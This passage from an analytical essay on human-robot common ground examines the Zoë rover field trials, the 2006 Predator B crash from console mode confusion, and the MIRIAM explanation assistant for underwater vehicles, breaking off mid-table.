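The researchers interpreted what they saw with a theory of conversation developed by the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues, in which people build common ground in two steps, presentation and acceptance. In the presentation, Ann might tell Ben that John is going on holiday tomorrow. Ben then has to give some evidence that he has understood. If he instead asks which John she means, Ann knows to add a surname. They continue until both believe that Ben has understood well enough for their purposes.

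Zoë's data counted as a presentation, but the rover's software had no way to detect whether the scientists in Pittsburgh had understood it, whereas a person will usually try again when a listener looks puzzled. The scientists, in turn, presented a plan and had to wait for the data to find out what the rover had done with it.

Stubbs and her colleagues searched emails, plans and their own field notes for errors and miscommunications, then judged whether each one arose because the people and the rover lacked shared knowledge. They found 57 of these common-ground problems in two weeks of 2004 and 91 in 23 days of 2005, or about four a day in both years. An appendix to the thesis breaks down the 2005 problems by who was missing information.

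| Who lacked information | Instances in 2005 | Most frequent kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 63 | Wanting information they did not have (21) |
| Engineers or rover | 45 | Misinterpreting the plan (18) |
| Both sides | 12 | Priorities (10) |
| Not classed as a common-ground problem | 93 | Bad data (56) |

The table counts instances, so a problem that recurred on several days probably appears more than once. That would explain why the table lists 120 common-ground instances although the researchers counted 91 problems.

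Common ground covers much more than a mental model of the robot. Only 13 of the 213 problems were misunderstandings of what the rover could do, and another 11 were errors in the scientists' plans. Others concerned where the rover was or which tasks mattered most. Misunderstandings may also have caused some of the 56 cases of bad data, since Stubbs expected that better plans would have prevented part of them. All of these totals depend on the judgement of the observers, who decided what counted as a problem and what had caused it.

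### A glowing patch of desert

In 2004 the scientists received a fluorescence image, nearly half of which seemed to glow. The image caused great excitement because a glow could mean life, but a glow could also mean that the camera had broken or that something else had gone wrong. The scientists spent nearly a day on the image before concluding that the glow was sunlight.

The scientists never settled on a false belief, but they could not tell from the image alone which explanation was right. To suspect sunlight, they had to know enough about how the rover worked to realize that daylight could reach the imager and spoil its pictures. To confirm it, they needed to know how the light had fallen when the rover took the picture, which someone standing in the desert could probably have seen at a glance.

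In *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, an earlier report on the 2004 season, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006) concluded that the scientists made errors in commanding the rover and in interpreting its data. They attributed these errors to distance and to the teams' different disciplines.

### Photographs that missed their target

The scientists tried to reduce this kind of uncertainty by asking for context photographs. After the imager had examined a patch of ground, the rover would move a set distance and photograph the wider area with a camera on its mast. On the third day of the 2005 season, the scientists found that one of these photographs had gone wrong. The engineers had written in their report that the rover moved before taking it. The scientist who read this out was still "not sure why that happened".

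The next day the scientists worked out an explanation. At the end of each fluorescence sequence, the rover moved back half a metre and ploughed a furrow to mark the spot. The scientists had been asking for a move of 1.5 metres before the photograph. They changed this to 1 metre, apparently reasoning that they should subtract the half metre.

This correction was a mistake. The scientists used the new distance on several days, and on the tenth day they had trouble with a context photograph again. By the eleventh day they had realised that the rover needed the full 1.5 metres to return to its initial position, and they went back to the original figure.

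According to Stubbs, the scientists did not move the rover far enough because they did not realise it would plough a furrow. This does not fit the failure on the tenth day well, because they had known about the furrow for almost a week by then. It also does not explain the first failures, which happened at the same 1.5 metres that the team later restored.

The furrow was real and subtracting half a metre was reasonable to try, but the right distance also depended on where the camera pointed, which the scientists did not understand well. When the patch was missing from a photograph, they knew something was wrong, but the photograph looked much the same whether the rover had moved too far, moved too little or aimed badly. They could also test only one guess a day. The mistaken fix therefore lasted about a week, and because of it they lost information about the surroundings of some of their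 samples.

### Five measures of distance

The scientists also wanted to know exactly how far the rover had travelled and where it had collected each piece of data. They had trouble finding out, because the project had five different distances for the same journey:

- the distance that the scientists measured in their planning software
- the distance printed in the readable version of the plan
- the rover's odometric distance, a figure of the kind that vehicles usually get by counting wheel turns
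- the rover's own estimate of how far it had gone, which the team called telemetry
- the distance the rover had really moved

The team did not use GPS, because a rover on another planet would not have it.

Some of the scientists understood odometry and telemetry, but this helped them little in planning a route, because the distance they measured in the planning software could differ from the printed plan and from both of the rover's figures. They came to treat the engineers' daily report as the authority on distance, possibly because no other source was easy to consult.

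The discrepancies mattered because the scientists wanted regularly spaced samples so they could analyse them statistically. One of them said of the difficulty of planning, "This is a case of us thinking in numbers instead of in reality."

### Follow-up images that never came

For part of the 2005 season, Zoë carried software that let it collect scientific data on its own. As it drove between stops, it could take the reduced, chlorophyll-only set of images. If these showed signs of life, it was supposed to follow up with a full set.

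On the first day, a scientist noticed an image that seemed to need a follow-up and asked an engineer in the room whether the rover should have taken one, and the engineer agreed that it should have. Less than an hour and a half later, the engineer explained that the problem involved rounding and the way the software managed its resources. The rover always rounded fractional distances up, and the engineers had designed the program for much longer drives than the 180-metre routes the scientists preferred. Presumably, rounding up would hardly matter over several kilometres but used too much of the allowance for a short route.

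The scientists had this explanation on the first day, but they were still discussing missing follow-ups on days 2, 3, 4 and 15. Rounding was only one of the causes. The engineers in Chile knew that water on the rocks and sunlight under the rover sometimes interfered with the follow-ups, but the scientists did not. The scientists looked at the strength of the chlorophyll signal in each image and worked out the time of day to see whether sunlight could have been responsible.

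On day 15, one scientist suggested that the rover might be using the difference between a "before" and an "after" reading. An engineer replied that the program used raw signal values. Stray sunlight that brightened both readings equally would affect the raw values but not the difference between them, so a scientist who thought the rover used the difference would have less reason to worry about the sun. The discussion ended without an answer, and the scientists had lost full sets of images at places where chlorophyll had already shown up.

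### From what happened to why

Stubbs and colleagues rated the rover's autonomy separately for sensing, planning and acting. In 2004, autonomy was mostly low, and engineers often had to drive the rover by hand. In ordinary operation in 2005, Zoë drove itself between stops but otherwise followed the scientists' plan. When the new software was running, its autonomy was high in all three respects.

At the lower levels of autonomy, the scientists mostly struggled to find out what the rover had done and what its surroundings were. At the highest level, they usually knew what it had done, but not why. Among the problems that the researchers linked to autonomy, the main cause shifted almost entirely from missing context to a lack of transparency. Problems with understanding why the rover had done something also generally took more days to resolve.

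Questions about what happened concern situation awareness, and a photograph or message from the desert can often answer them. Explaining why the rover's software did something requires a structural model. Stubbs argued that even if the scientists had stood beside the rover, they would not necessarily have been able to tell why it stopped in one place or skipped a follow-up in another. Distance therefore only partly explains why an operator's wrong model goes uncorrected. It hides the ground and the weather, but an operator standing next to the robot can't see its program's decision rules either.

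The boundary between the two kinds of problem is blurry. Sunlight, which is part of the rover's surroundings, contributed to the missing follow-ups. The context photographs were a "what" problem, yet the scientists had trouble with them until the eleventh day.

The comparison between the two years is also weaker than it looks, because by 2005 the engineers had begun sending the daily report, which answered many questions about what had happened. The contrast within the 2005 season is better evidence that autonomy made the difference, because the scientists had the report both in ordinary operation and with the new software. But this evidence comes from one team and one prototype rover, which the engineers were constantly changing. People who use a finished product might have fewer decisions to puzzle over.

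The rate of common-ground problems stayed at about four a day, even though Zoë was much more autonomous in the second year.

### What the engineers could and could not explain

Some engineers sat with the scientists in Pittsburgh and could contact colleagues in the field. In 2004, the scientists learned about faults and failed instruments mainly from these engineers. In 2005, the engineers also explained how the rover's software made decisions.

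The engineers introduced the daily report because of the difficulties of 2004. It listed which actions the rover had carried out, which had succeeded and which instruments had failed. Stubbs and colleagues regarded it as a substitute for information the rover should have supplied itself. The report didn't explain the rover's decisions, so it helped much more with the context photographs than with the missing follow-ups.

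The scientists could ask the engineers about something odd only after they had noticed it. Also, no single person on the project seems to have held all of "the designer's model". The engineer in Pittsburgh could explain the rounding, but the people who had seen water on the rocks were in Chile. A real mission to Mars would have no engineers next to the rover to make such observations.

The engineers misunderstood what the scientists wanted. In 2005 the scientists designed a standard set of measurements to repeat in many places and compare. The final version had a full set of fluorescence images at the start, after 90 metres and after 180 metres, with chlorophyll images in between. The scientists could use the data only if the set was complete, but the planning software had no way to mark a group of actions as all-or-nothing.

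The name of this procedure appeared in the plans from the fourth day, but the observers did not hear an engineer use it until the sixteenth. On the seventeenth day, the engineers in the field discussed whether to begin a route halfway along. One recalled that the scientists saw no value in half a route, but could not say where he had read this. Another decided to go ahead and wait for complaints, which followed. Stubbs counted ten instances in 2005 that involved spoiled versions of this procedure. The plan did not convey the scientists' purpose, so knowing more about the rover would not have helped them here.

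### A stand-in for the rover

Stubbs's remedy came partly from a failed attempt to photograph a trench. The scientists wanted the rover to plough away the surface and take a fluorescence image of the exposed soil. To aim the imager, they had to combine the width of the trench with the positions of the camera, its housing and the rover's centre. They had assumed the trench was twice its actual width. They also discovered that a setting of zero centred the camera's housing on the rover, leaving the lens 6 centimetres off. An engineer emailed them suggested settings, which they assumed were in millimetres but still could not understand. The next day they learned that the image had missed the trench by a wide margin.

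A computer could do this geometry easily. Stubbs also noticed that a faulty plan wasted a day of the rover's time, whereas another hour or two of work on the plan delayed almost nothing, because the rover had already stopped for the day. She therefore proposed a robot proxy, a program on the scientists' side that would respond to a draft plan in the rover's place.

Her proxy had three parts. The first recorded the user's goals and list of actions, including which measurements should cover the same target and how far apart they should be. It could also mark a group of actions as worthless unless the rover completed all of them. The second modeled the rover's shape, its instruments and their current condition. The third checked the plan against the other two. It checked each action for broken instruments and impossible settings, then whether the actions at each stop covered their targets, and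 finally the distances between stops. If a check failed, the proxy reported the fault and suggested a repair, and the user could revise the plan and try again. This gave the user a version of the acceptance step before sending the plan.

### Testing the proxy

Stubbs tested the idea in two experiments, both with simulated robots. Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) reported the first in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*. Thirty-six graduate students and staff, chosen for their background in computer science, had to uncover a message on three dirt-covered fragments of a stone tablet. For each fragment they chose from five plans, only one of which would produce a complete picture. If they chose wrongly, they could try again with five new plans, up to three attempts in all.

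Half of the participants had a simple proxy. Before sending a plan, they could ask up to twice for a scale drawing of the robot, the fragment and the area that an instrument would cover. The proxy group sent a correct plan in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent for the control group. The proxy group also needed fewer attempts, felt more effective and had a stronger sense of collaborating with the system.

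According to the paper's abstract, the proxy also gave people more accurate mental models, but the evidence for this is weak. In a quiz on the robot's structure and abilities, the proxy group averaged 54 per cent and the control group 45 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was weak statistical evidence that the proxy helped more on some questions than on others. People with higher quiz scores tended to need fewer attempts, but this does not show that the proxy taught them anything.

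The better performance does not require better understanding either. Someone who picked plans at random would find a correct one within three attempts about 49 per cent of the time. If that person could recognise a good drawing and check two of the five plans before each attempt, the figure would rise to 94 per cent. The thesis also describes the limit as two checks for the whole fragment, which would give about 74 per cent. The real participants' results were close to these figures, so the proxy may have helped mainly by letting people reject bad plans.

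The second experiment used the full program and a more open task. Sixteen graduate students in robotics, eight with the proxy and eight without, directed a simulated robot in the Atacama. They sent it to three new places and at each one wrote their own plans, up to three per rock, for photographing a rock with a fluorescence imager and a spectrometer. The robot consistently turned a little less than commanded, as a real one might. The proxy warned its users if the two images would not overlap enough to cover a rock, and drew where the robot would end up and what each instrument would see.

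Seven of the eight people with the proxy identified all the simulated life correctly, compared with five of the eight without it, but this difference was not reliable. The proxy group sent significantly fewer plans, and their fluorescence images showed more of the rock. The groups did not differ with the spectrometer, which had a wider field of view and was easier to aim. They were also equally good at placing the robot's next stop at the required distance.

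After sending each plan but before seeing the results, the participants predicted what the robot would have done. People with the proxy predicted more accurately whether the images would overlap and how much of the rock each would show. They were also slightly better at estimating the robot's final distance from the rock, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract of *Robot-Proxy Grounding* fairly describes these results as more accurate information about the robot's state and surroundings. But the proxy users could have been remembering a drawing they had looked at a minute earlier. Having them make predictions about a new rock without the proxy would have been a better test of their mental models.

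The participants were also robotics students, who, as Stubbs acknowledged, are more like expert roboticists than like the scientists who take part in such missions. Biologists might gain more from a proxy because they have more to learn, or they might misread its drawings.

By the end, every proxy user strongly agreed that they had known what they were doing when they sent their last plan, while the others averaged 3.75 on a scale of 1 to 5. The proxy users' confidence was reasonable in a simulation, because the proxy checked plans in the same kind of simulator that then carried them out. In a real desert, users might be just as confident even if the proxy's model of the ground were wrong.

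A working proxy would probably have caught the badly aimed image of the trench, and perhaps the mistaken change to the context photographs, because both depended on geometry it could calculate. It could not have predicted the sunlight in the glowing image without a model of the light. The missing follow-ups would have been harder to catch, because Stubbs's program checked plans for what the rover would do at its stops, while the follow-ups depended on decisions the rover made while driving between them. A proxy would have had to run the rover's own decision software on the 180-metre route to expose the rounding. Stubbs suggested that a future version could detect a user's confusion and explain the reasons for a decision. Other researchers have since had robots give explanations during a mission, or computed which facts an operator needs to hear.

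## The 2006 Predator B crash near Nogales: one lever with two functions

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on border patrol crashed northwest of Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The pilot, sitting in a control station at an army airfield, had cut off the engine's fuel without realising it. The scientists directing Zoë had a day between plans to work out what had gone wrong, but the pilot had about two minutes before he lost contact with the aircraft.

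The crash was the first unmanned aircraft accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the night's events from recorded data and interviews. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, examines the design of the control station more closely.

### The lever and the switch between consoles

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the second. Either console could fly the aircraft, so both had the same levers. The condition lever controlled the engine when its console was flying the aircraft and the camera's iris when its console was operating the camera.

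| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle, so the pilot had to push it forward to match his own before moving control to that console.

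A log in the control station listed 16 console lockups since the previous December, and nobody had found the cause. Two had happened just before this flight, and a technician had dealt with them by swapping processor cards between the consoles.

The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00. Soon afterwards, the lower screen of his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent he needed the other console, and the agent left the control station. The pilot checked that the second console's ignition and stability system were on, but he did not consult the checklist or match the levers. He later told investigators he had been in a "hurry".

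| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | Condition lever is in the position that stops the engine |
| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | Camera picture is lost |
| 03:33:48 | Speed warning; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | Aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video are lost |

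### What the pilot saw and what he believed

After the switch, the pilot noticed that the aircraft was not holding its altitude, but he did not know why. The first console's head-up display normally showed engine data, which turned red if something was wrong. The second console's display omitted this data because a camera operator does not need it.

The engine-out warning appeared on the lower display within four seconds, but that display could highlight several warnings at once, in no order of urgency. An alarm also sounded, with the same tone it used for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

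According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. This was a reasonable guess, because he had just seen one console freeze, and what Norman calls the system image was much the same for a frozen console as for a stopped engine. But if he thought the console had locked up, he had little reason to check its levers. The NTSB later found that the console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

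The crew instead switched off the ground terminal that communicated with the aircraft. They wanted to trigger the lost-link procedure, a programmed route the aircraft flies by itself when it loses contact. The pilot expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until the crew could restore the link.

He had also phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar nearby. The instructor arrived shortly after the terminal shut down, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. The exact time is unknown because the recordings had probably ended by then. By the time he tried to regain contact, the aircraft had dropped too low for the radio link to reach it.

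### What the aircraft did on its own

With its engine stopped, the Predator ran on battery power and shut down some systems to save electricity, including the satellite link and the transponder, which identified the aircraft to air traffic control. The engine could normally restart itself in flight, but not with the lever in the middle position, and the automatic ignition also needed the satellite link. The crew had switched off the ground terminal, which cut the link they needed to reopen the fuel valve. The aircraft began its lost-link route but could only glide, and it hit the ground at about 03:50.

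Carrigan, Long and colleagues argued in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that these backup systems gave the operators a false sense of security. A stopped engine disabled both the satellite link and the automatic restart, although they looked like separate protections. Relying on the lost-link procedure was overtrust, because the procedure was designed for an aircraft with power.

The pilots had also misunderstood the lost-link procedure. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. An aircraft already above its lost-link altitude skips the opening climb. The accident pilot expected the Predator to climb first, but it probably would not have done so even with a working engine. The NTSB found that pilots did not know the route's initial path.

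### Mode confusion, from word processors to cockpits

Mode confusion occurs when a control or display means different things in different states of a machine and the user acts on the wrong meaning. Early research on it dealt mostly with simple devices such as word processors. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, extended the idea to airline cockpits, where automation could also change modes without a direct command from the pilot.

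In one airliner they described, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost identical, so pilots had to check a separate indication to know which one the autopilot would follow.

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with several unusual events. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the autothrottle was still controlling engine power automatically. Only four managed the automation without any errors. Sarter and Woods traced such problems to faulty mental models and to displays that made the automation's state hard to follow. They regarded a mode error as a joint failure of a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that gives one action several meanings.

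Carrigan and colleagues described the Nogales crash as mode confusion too. The label fits, although the pilot knew he was changing the second console's role. He overlooked the effect of that change on a lever that nobody had moved.

### How a model without the mode can last

A pilot can leave the mode out of a mental model and still be right on almost every flight. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) proposed that people tend to drop a condition from a rule if the condition is nearly always true. He called this frequential simplification.

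His main example was a button on the Boeing 737 that tells the autopilot to hold the current altitude. The button works unless the autopilot is following the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots seldom need to level off at that point, so some remember only that the button holds the altitude. When air traffic control asks them to level off during an approach, they press the button repeatedly and nothing happens.

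The aborted take-offs fit the same pattern. Above 64 knots, pulling back the thrust levers is enough to stop the engines from driving the aircraft forward, because the autothrottle has stopped moving the levers. Below that speed, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it first. Pilots usually practised aborting at high speed, where the simpler rule works. Javaux's explanation is plausible, but he relied on instructors' estimates of how often each condition arose rather than measuring the frequencies directly.

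Operators could form a similarly simplified picture of the Predator's lever. A camera operator could treat the middle position as the one that locks the iris, and a pilot could treat the forward position as the one that keeps the engine running. Both rules held for whole shifts at a time, but they left out that the lever's function depended on which console was being used to fly the aircraft. This became apparent only when control switched between consoles.

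The accident pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose consoles had no condition lever to match when switching between them. If he had switched consoles on that aircraft, he had learned a routine that was safe there. He had 27 hours on the Predator B, five of them in training flights. No simulator was available, and his training records listed no specific practice in switching consoles. He had not completed five training events, including two on handover procedures.

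### A checklist in place of an explanation

The checklist for changing consoles had five items: turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and match the condition, speed and power levers. The pilot did only the first two. The checklist also required a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and under CBP's procedures the technician should have filled in as co-pilot, but neither happened.

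A checklist can substitute for a structural model because people can follow it correctly without knowing why it works. Four pilots correctly handled the aborted take-off in Sarter and Woods's study. One of them did not understand what the automation was doing and explained that he was trying to comply with standard procedures. The Predator pilot could likewise have kept the engine running by matching the levers, whether or not he knew about the fuel valve.

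But the five items gave no reasons. An operator who knows only that the levers should match may treat matching them as routine and skip it when time is short. One who keeps in mind that the middle position closes the fuel valve will treat it as the most urgent item on the list, and can also trace a loss of altitude back to the lever, which the checklist does not teach.

Training can encourage the same dependence on procedure. In a 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020), the Flight Safety Foundation blamed pilots' poor understanding of autopilot modes partly on training that emphasised "button pushing" over accurate mental models. Explanations do not solve the whole problem, because some of Sarter and Woods's pilots could describe the relevant modes after the flight but had failed to use that knowledge during the take-off.

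### The skipped checklist and the design of the console

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. CBP had approved him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. The contributing factors were the repeated, unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate oversight of the programme. The NTSB did not list the design of the lever or the warnings as a cause or a contributing factor.

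Good evidence supports blaming the way the crew worked. The checklist was available at the console, the pilot admitted he had not matched the levers, and the instructor recognised the mistake as soon as he looked. Carrigan and colleagues accepted that an instructor in the room might well have prevented the error or caught it in time.

The best evidence against the console's design is that a different crew had already made the same mistake. In July 2004, the engine of an Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft, also stopped after its crew switched operating positions and cut off the fuel, though they were able to restart it. This suggests that the design made the mistake easy to make. Nothing in the Predator's control station blocked a transfer when the levers were in different positions.

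Carrigan and colleagues argued that the NTSB concentrated too much on operators' errors, and that the console should have given a warning and refused the transfer. Their criticism applies more to the statement of probable cause than to the letter to CBP. The letter's first recommendation was to modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine inadvertently. The second was to give distinct warnings of critical faults, in order of urgency.

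The NTSB also recommended that CBP find the cause of the lockups, make pilots proficient in emergency procedures, teach them what the aircraft would do after losing its link, and keep a backup pilot available. Seventeen of the 22 recommendations went to CBP, and none of those 17 was to rewrite the checklist.

The skipped checklist explains why the engine stopped, but the poor warnings and missing engine data better explain why the crew failed to restart it. The evidence that the pilot had a wrong mental model is also stronger for the failed restart. He admitted that he failed to match the levers in his hurry, which suggests that he may have known about the step. But once the aircraft began to sink, he blamed the console and did not connect the loss of height with the lever in front of him. A lockout would have prevented the shutdown even if he had never learned what the lever did.

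### Drone control stations since the crash

Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that General Atomics later changed its hardware and software to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. In 2012 they surveyed 39 pilots and sensor operators who flew the company's aircraft. Thirty-four agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent such shutdowns, but only 24 agreed that it had adequate audible warnings of critical faults. Twenty-one disagreed that the controls reflected modern human-factors engineering, which fits designs to the people who use them. Concannon worked for General Atomics. The survey recorded crews' opinions of the controls but did not test how well they used them.

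Remote crews also change over differently from airline crews. In Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand*, a specialist named Hobbs points out that a drone pilot may hand over control in flight to someone on another continent and then go home. He suggests restricting interruptions in the control station during these handovers, much as airlines restrict them in the cockpit at low altitude.

Some researchers have more recently tried to make mode changes easier to notice. *SafeSpect* (2025) tested an augmented-reality display that overlays flight information on the pilot's view during drone inspections. The results suggested that the display can help pilots notice interruptions to a mode and move between control modes. Some visual cues became less useful as the drone flew further away, which limits what the study can show about an aircraft the pilot never sees.

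Sarter and Woods suggested in 1993 that sound or touch could signal a change of mode when a pilot's eyes were busy. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested touch feedback for a related purpose, with 18 people who monitored self-driving ground vehicles and drones in hazardous conditions. Touch signals, with or without a visual display, improved situation awareness compared with the visual display alone and did not add to the workload. Participants reported less understanding and a heavier workload with the drone than with the ground vehicle, but these self-ratings do not show whether anyone understood how the drone worked.

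## Underwater and inspection robots that explain themselves in words

The Predator's pilot could see that his aircraft was losing height, but he could not ask the control station why. In the late 2010s, researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh developed MIRIAM, a chat assistant that lets people who supervise autonomous underwater vehicles ask such questions. They worked with SeeByte, which makes control software for marine robots.

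Underwater vehicles are especially hard to follow from a distance. Their messages travel as sound, which carries little data and often fails to get through, so the vehicles must make many decisions alone. If a current changes or a sensor detects something of interest, a vehicle may leave the route its operator approved and start a different task. The operator sees only that the vehicle's track on the map has changed direction, with no obvious reason.

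MIRIAM's chat window sits beside that map. The operator can type a question about a vehicle's battery, progress or arrival time and get a one-line reply. *MIRIAM* (2018), a short demonstration paper, adds that the system posts unprompted warnings about faults and pins the critical ones to the screen. The replies come from fixed templates because customers in the military and the energy industry did not want wording that varied.

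In their 2020 proposal, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues gave the assistant a larger role, mediating between one operator and several robots that all work differently. The operator would request an inspection of an area, and the assistant would advise on which robots to send, ruling out one with a low battery or no camera. The researchers expected these exchanges to teach operators what the robots could do and to reduce the training they needed on each machine. They had also begun using a social robot called Furhat to give the assistant a face, so that gaze and expression could replace some of the talk. In Norman's terms, the assistant would give the system image a part that responds to the user's questions, which his refrigerator lacked.

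### Keeping track of a mission

An early version of MIRIAM could report facts about a mission but not the reasons for a vehicle's behaviour. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) tried it with 16 SeeByte employees who had all worked on the original control software. The participants watched a simulated mission at eight times its normal speed, with the map and the chat side by side. The researchers paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all, such as whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached its recovery point.

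On average, participants answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. They used the chat for a median of six answers and the map for four, including answers that drew on both. This was surprising because they had helped to build the map display. Participants who used the chat more also answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams.

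Robb and colleagues concluded that adding a chat supports situation awareness. Their evidence is limited because every participant had the chat, so they could not compare it with the map alone. The chat may simply have been the easiest place to find the exact figures that some questions required. Their participants also differed about as much as possible from the operators in the 2020 proposal, who had no part in designing the system.

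One participant complained that MIRIAM could report a "general electric fault" but could not explain what that was. The team later added definitions and explanations of behaviour.

A chat can also introduce its own mistakes. MIRIAM responded suitably to 79 per cent of what people typed, or 86 per cent excluding misspelt and off-topic entries. Many of its failures were easy to notice, because it replied that it did not know. *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* describes a subtler problem. Participants typed reports in ordinary English, then accepted or rejected a program's translations of them into a more formal language. The translations were right 92 per cent of the time, and some people accepted wrong ones, probably because they had come to expect them to be right.

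### From an expert's commentary to an answer

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes where MIRIAM's explanations of the vehicle's behaviour come from. An expert watched videos of missions on the map display and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, a branching diagram that leads from a behaviour to its possible reasons, and from each reason to further detail.

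Suppose a vehicle starts to spiral upwards. It may be going up for a GPS fix, which it cannot get underwater, or rising to 5 metres, a safe depth for travelling to its next task. When the operator asks why, MIRIAM checks these reasons against the vehicle's current task and history. If the data fit both, MIRIAM lists both with medium confidence. If the operator asks again once more data have arrived, MIRIAM may give a single reason with high confidence. High confidence means above 80 per cent, medium means 40 to 80 per cent, and low means below 40 per cent.

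MIRIAM also accepts "why not" questions. An operator can ask why the vehicle has not taken a GPS fix for a long time, and learn that its rules forbid a fix on the way to its next point. Knowing this rule helps the operator predict what the vehicle will do on a later trip, so it contributes more to a structural model than the answer about the spiral, which only describes what the vehicle is doing now.

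The method works with any control software, even a neural network that nobody can interpret, because it needs only an expert who can make sense of the vehicle's behaviour. The explanations therefore describe the expert's understanding of the software, which may differ from what the software does. "High confidence" means that the mission data fit one branch of the expert's tree well. If a vehicle surfaced because of a programming error the expert had never seen, the tree would have no branch for it, and MIRIAM might report with high confidence that the vehicle surfaced for a GPS fix.

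Researchers on explanation call an account plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it describes the process that produced the behaviour. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that human accounts can also be plausible without being faithful. In one experiment it cites, people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. An expert who comments on a vehicle has even less access to the process behind its behaviour than people have to the process behind their own decisions.

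Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the explanations to suit operators because the expert came from the same group of users. That probably makes the answers easier to follow. It also means that MIRIAM passes on an experienced user's model, including any mistakes that experienced users share, instead of the designer's.

The Heriot-Watt group later relied less on the expert. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) distilled the vehicle's decision-making into a simpler decision tree and turned the tree's output into sentences. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) used a simplified model alongside a tree drawn from an interview with an expert, and let operators ask what the vehicle would do if its internal state changed. Such questions would have helped the operator who wanted to switch off the grating robot's automatic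 halt. But the answers depend on the accuracy of the simplified model, which is most likely to be wrong in rare situations.

### Soundness and completeness

Designers have to decide how much to put in an explanation. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied two aspects of this choice separately, soundness and completeness. Soundness is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, so an explanation that replaces a complicated program with one simple rule is less sound. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. An explanation that describes only half of the program is less complete, even if the description is accurate.

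The researchers tested both soundness and completeness with a program that recommended music. For each user, the program found 15 people with similar tastes among 200,000 listeners, picked artists those people played, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs each, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the program had chosen each song. The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real decision trees, and the least sound replaced them all with a rule about a single feature of the song. The more complete explanations described more of the steps and more of the similar listeners.

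The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were very sound and very complete. People who had sound but incomplete explanations scored among the lowest. Those with complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average score and thought the effort most worthwhile, but they trusted the explanations least.

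Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but with only four or five people in each group, the evidence is only suggestive. More strikingly, all 17 people at some point assumed the program had information it didn't, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of their sheets listed every feature the program used.

### Brief answers, detailed answers and a changed mind

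The Heriot-Watt researchers borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" but changed what they meant. In their experiment, soundness is the level of detail in an answer. They classed "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" as low in soundness, although it is just as true as a longer answer which adds that the fix will improve the survey data. Completeness is the number of possible reasons an answer gives. A complete answer from MIRIAM can therefore include reasons that turn out to be wrong, whereas Kulesza's complete explanations described more of what the program actually did.

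Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, recruited 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers, and divided them into three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three mission videos in the same order, with a chat beside the map, but each group saw a different style of answer in the chat. In the first video, the user in the chat asked why the vehicle was spiralling down. In the second, the user asked why it was spiralling up, then asked again and was given a different reason as the most likely one. In the third, the user asked why the vehicle was not doing one of its tasks.

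After each video, participants rated how much they agreed that the explanations had helped them better understand what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. The table gives the means, all on scales from 1 to 7 except for trust.

| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
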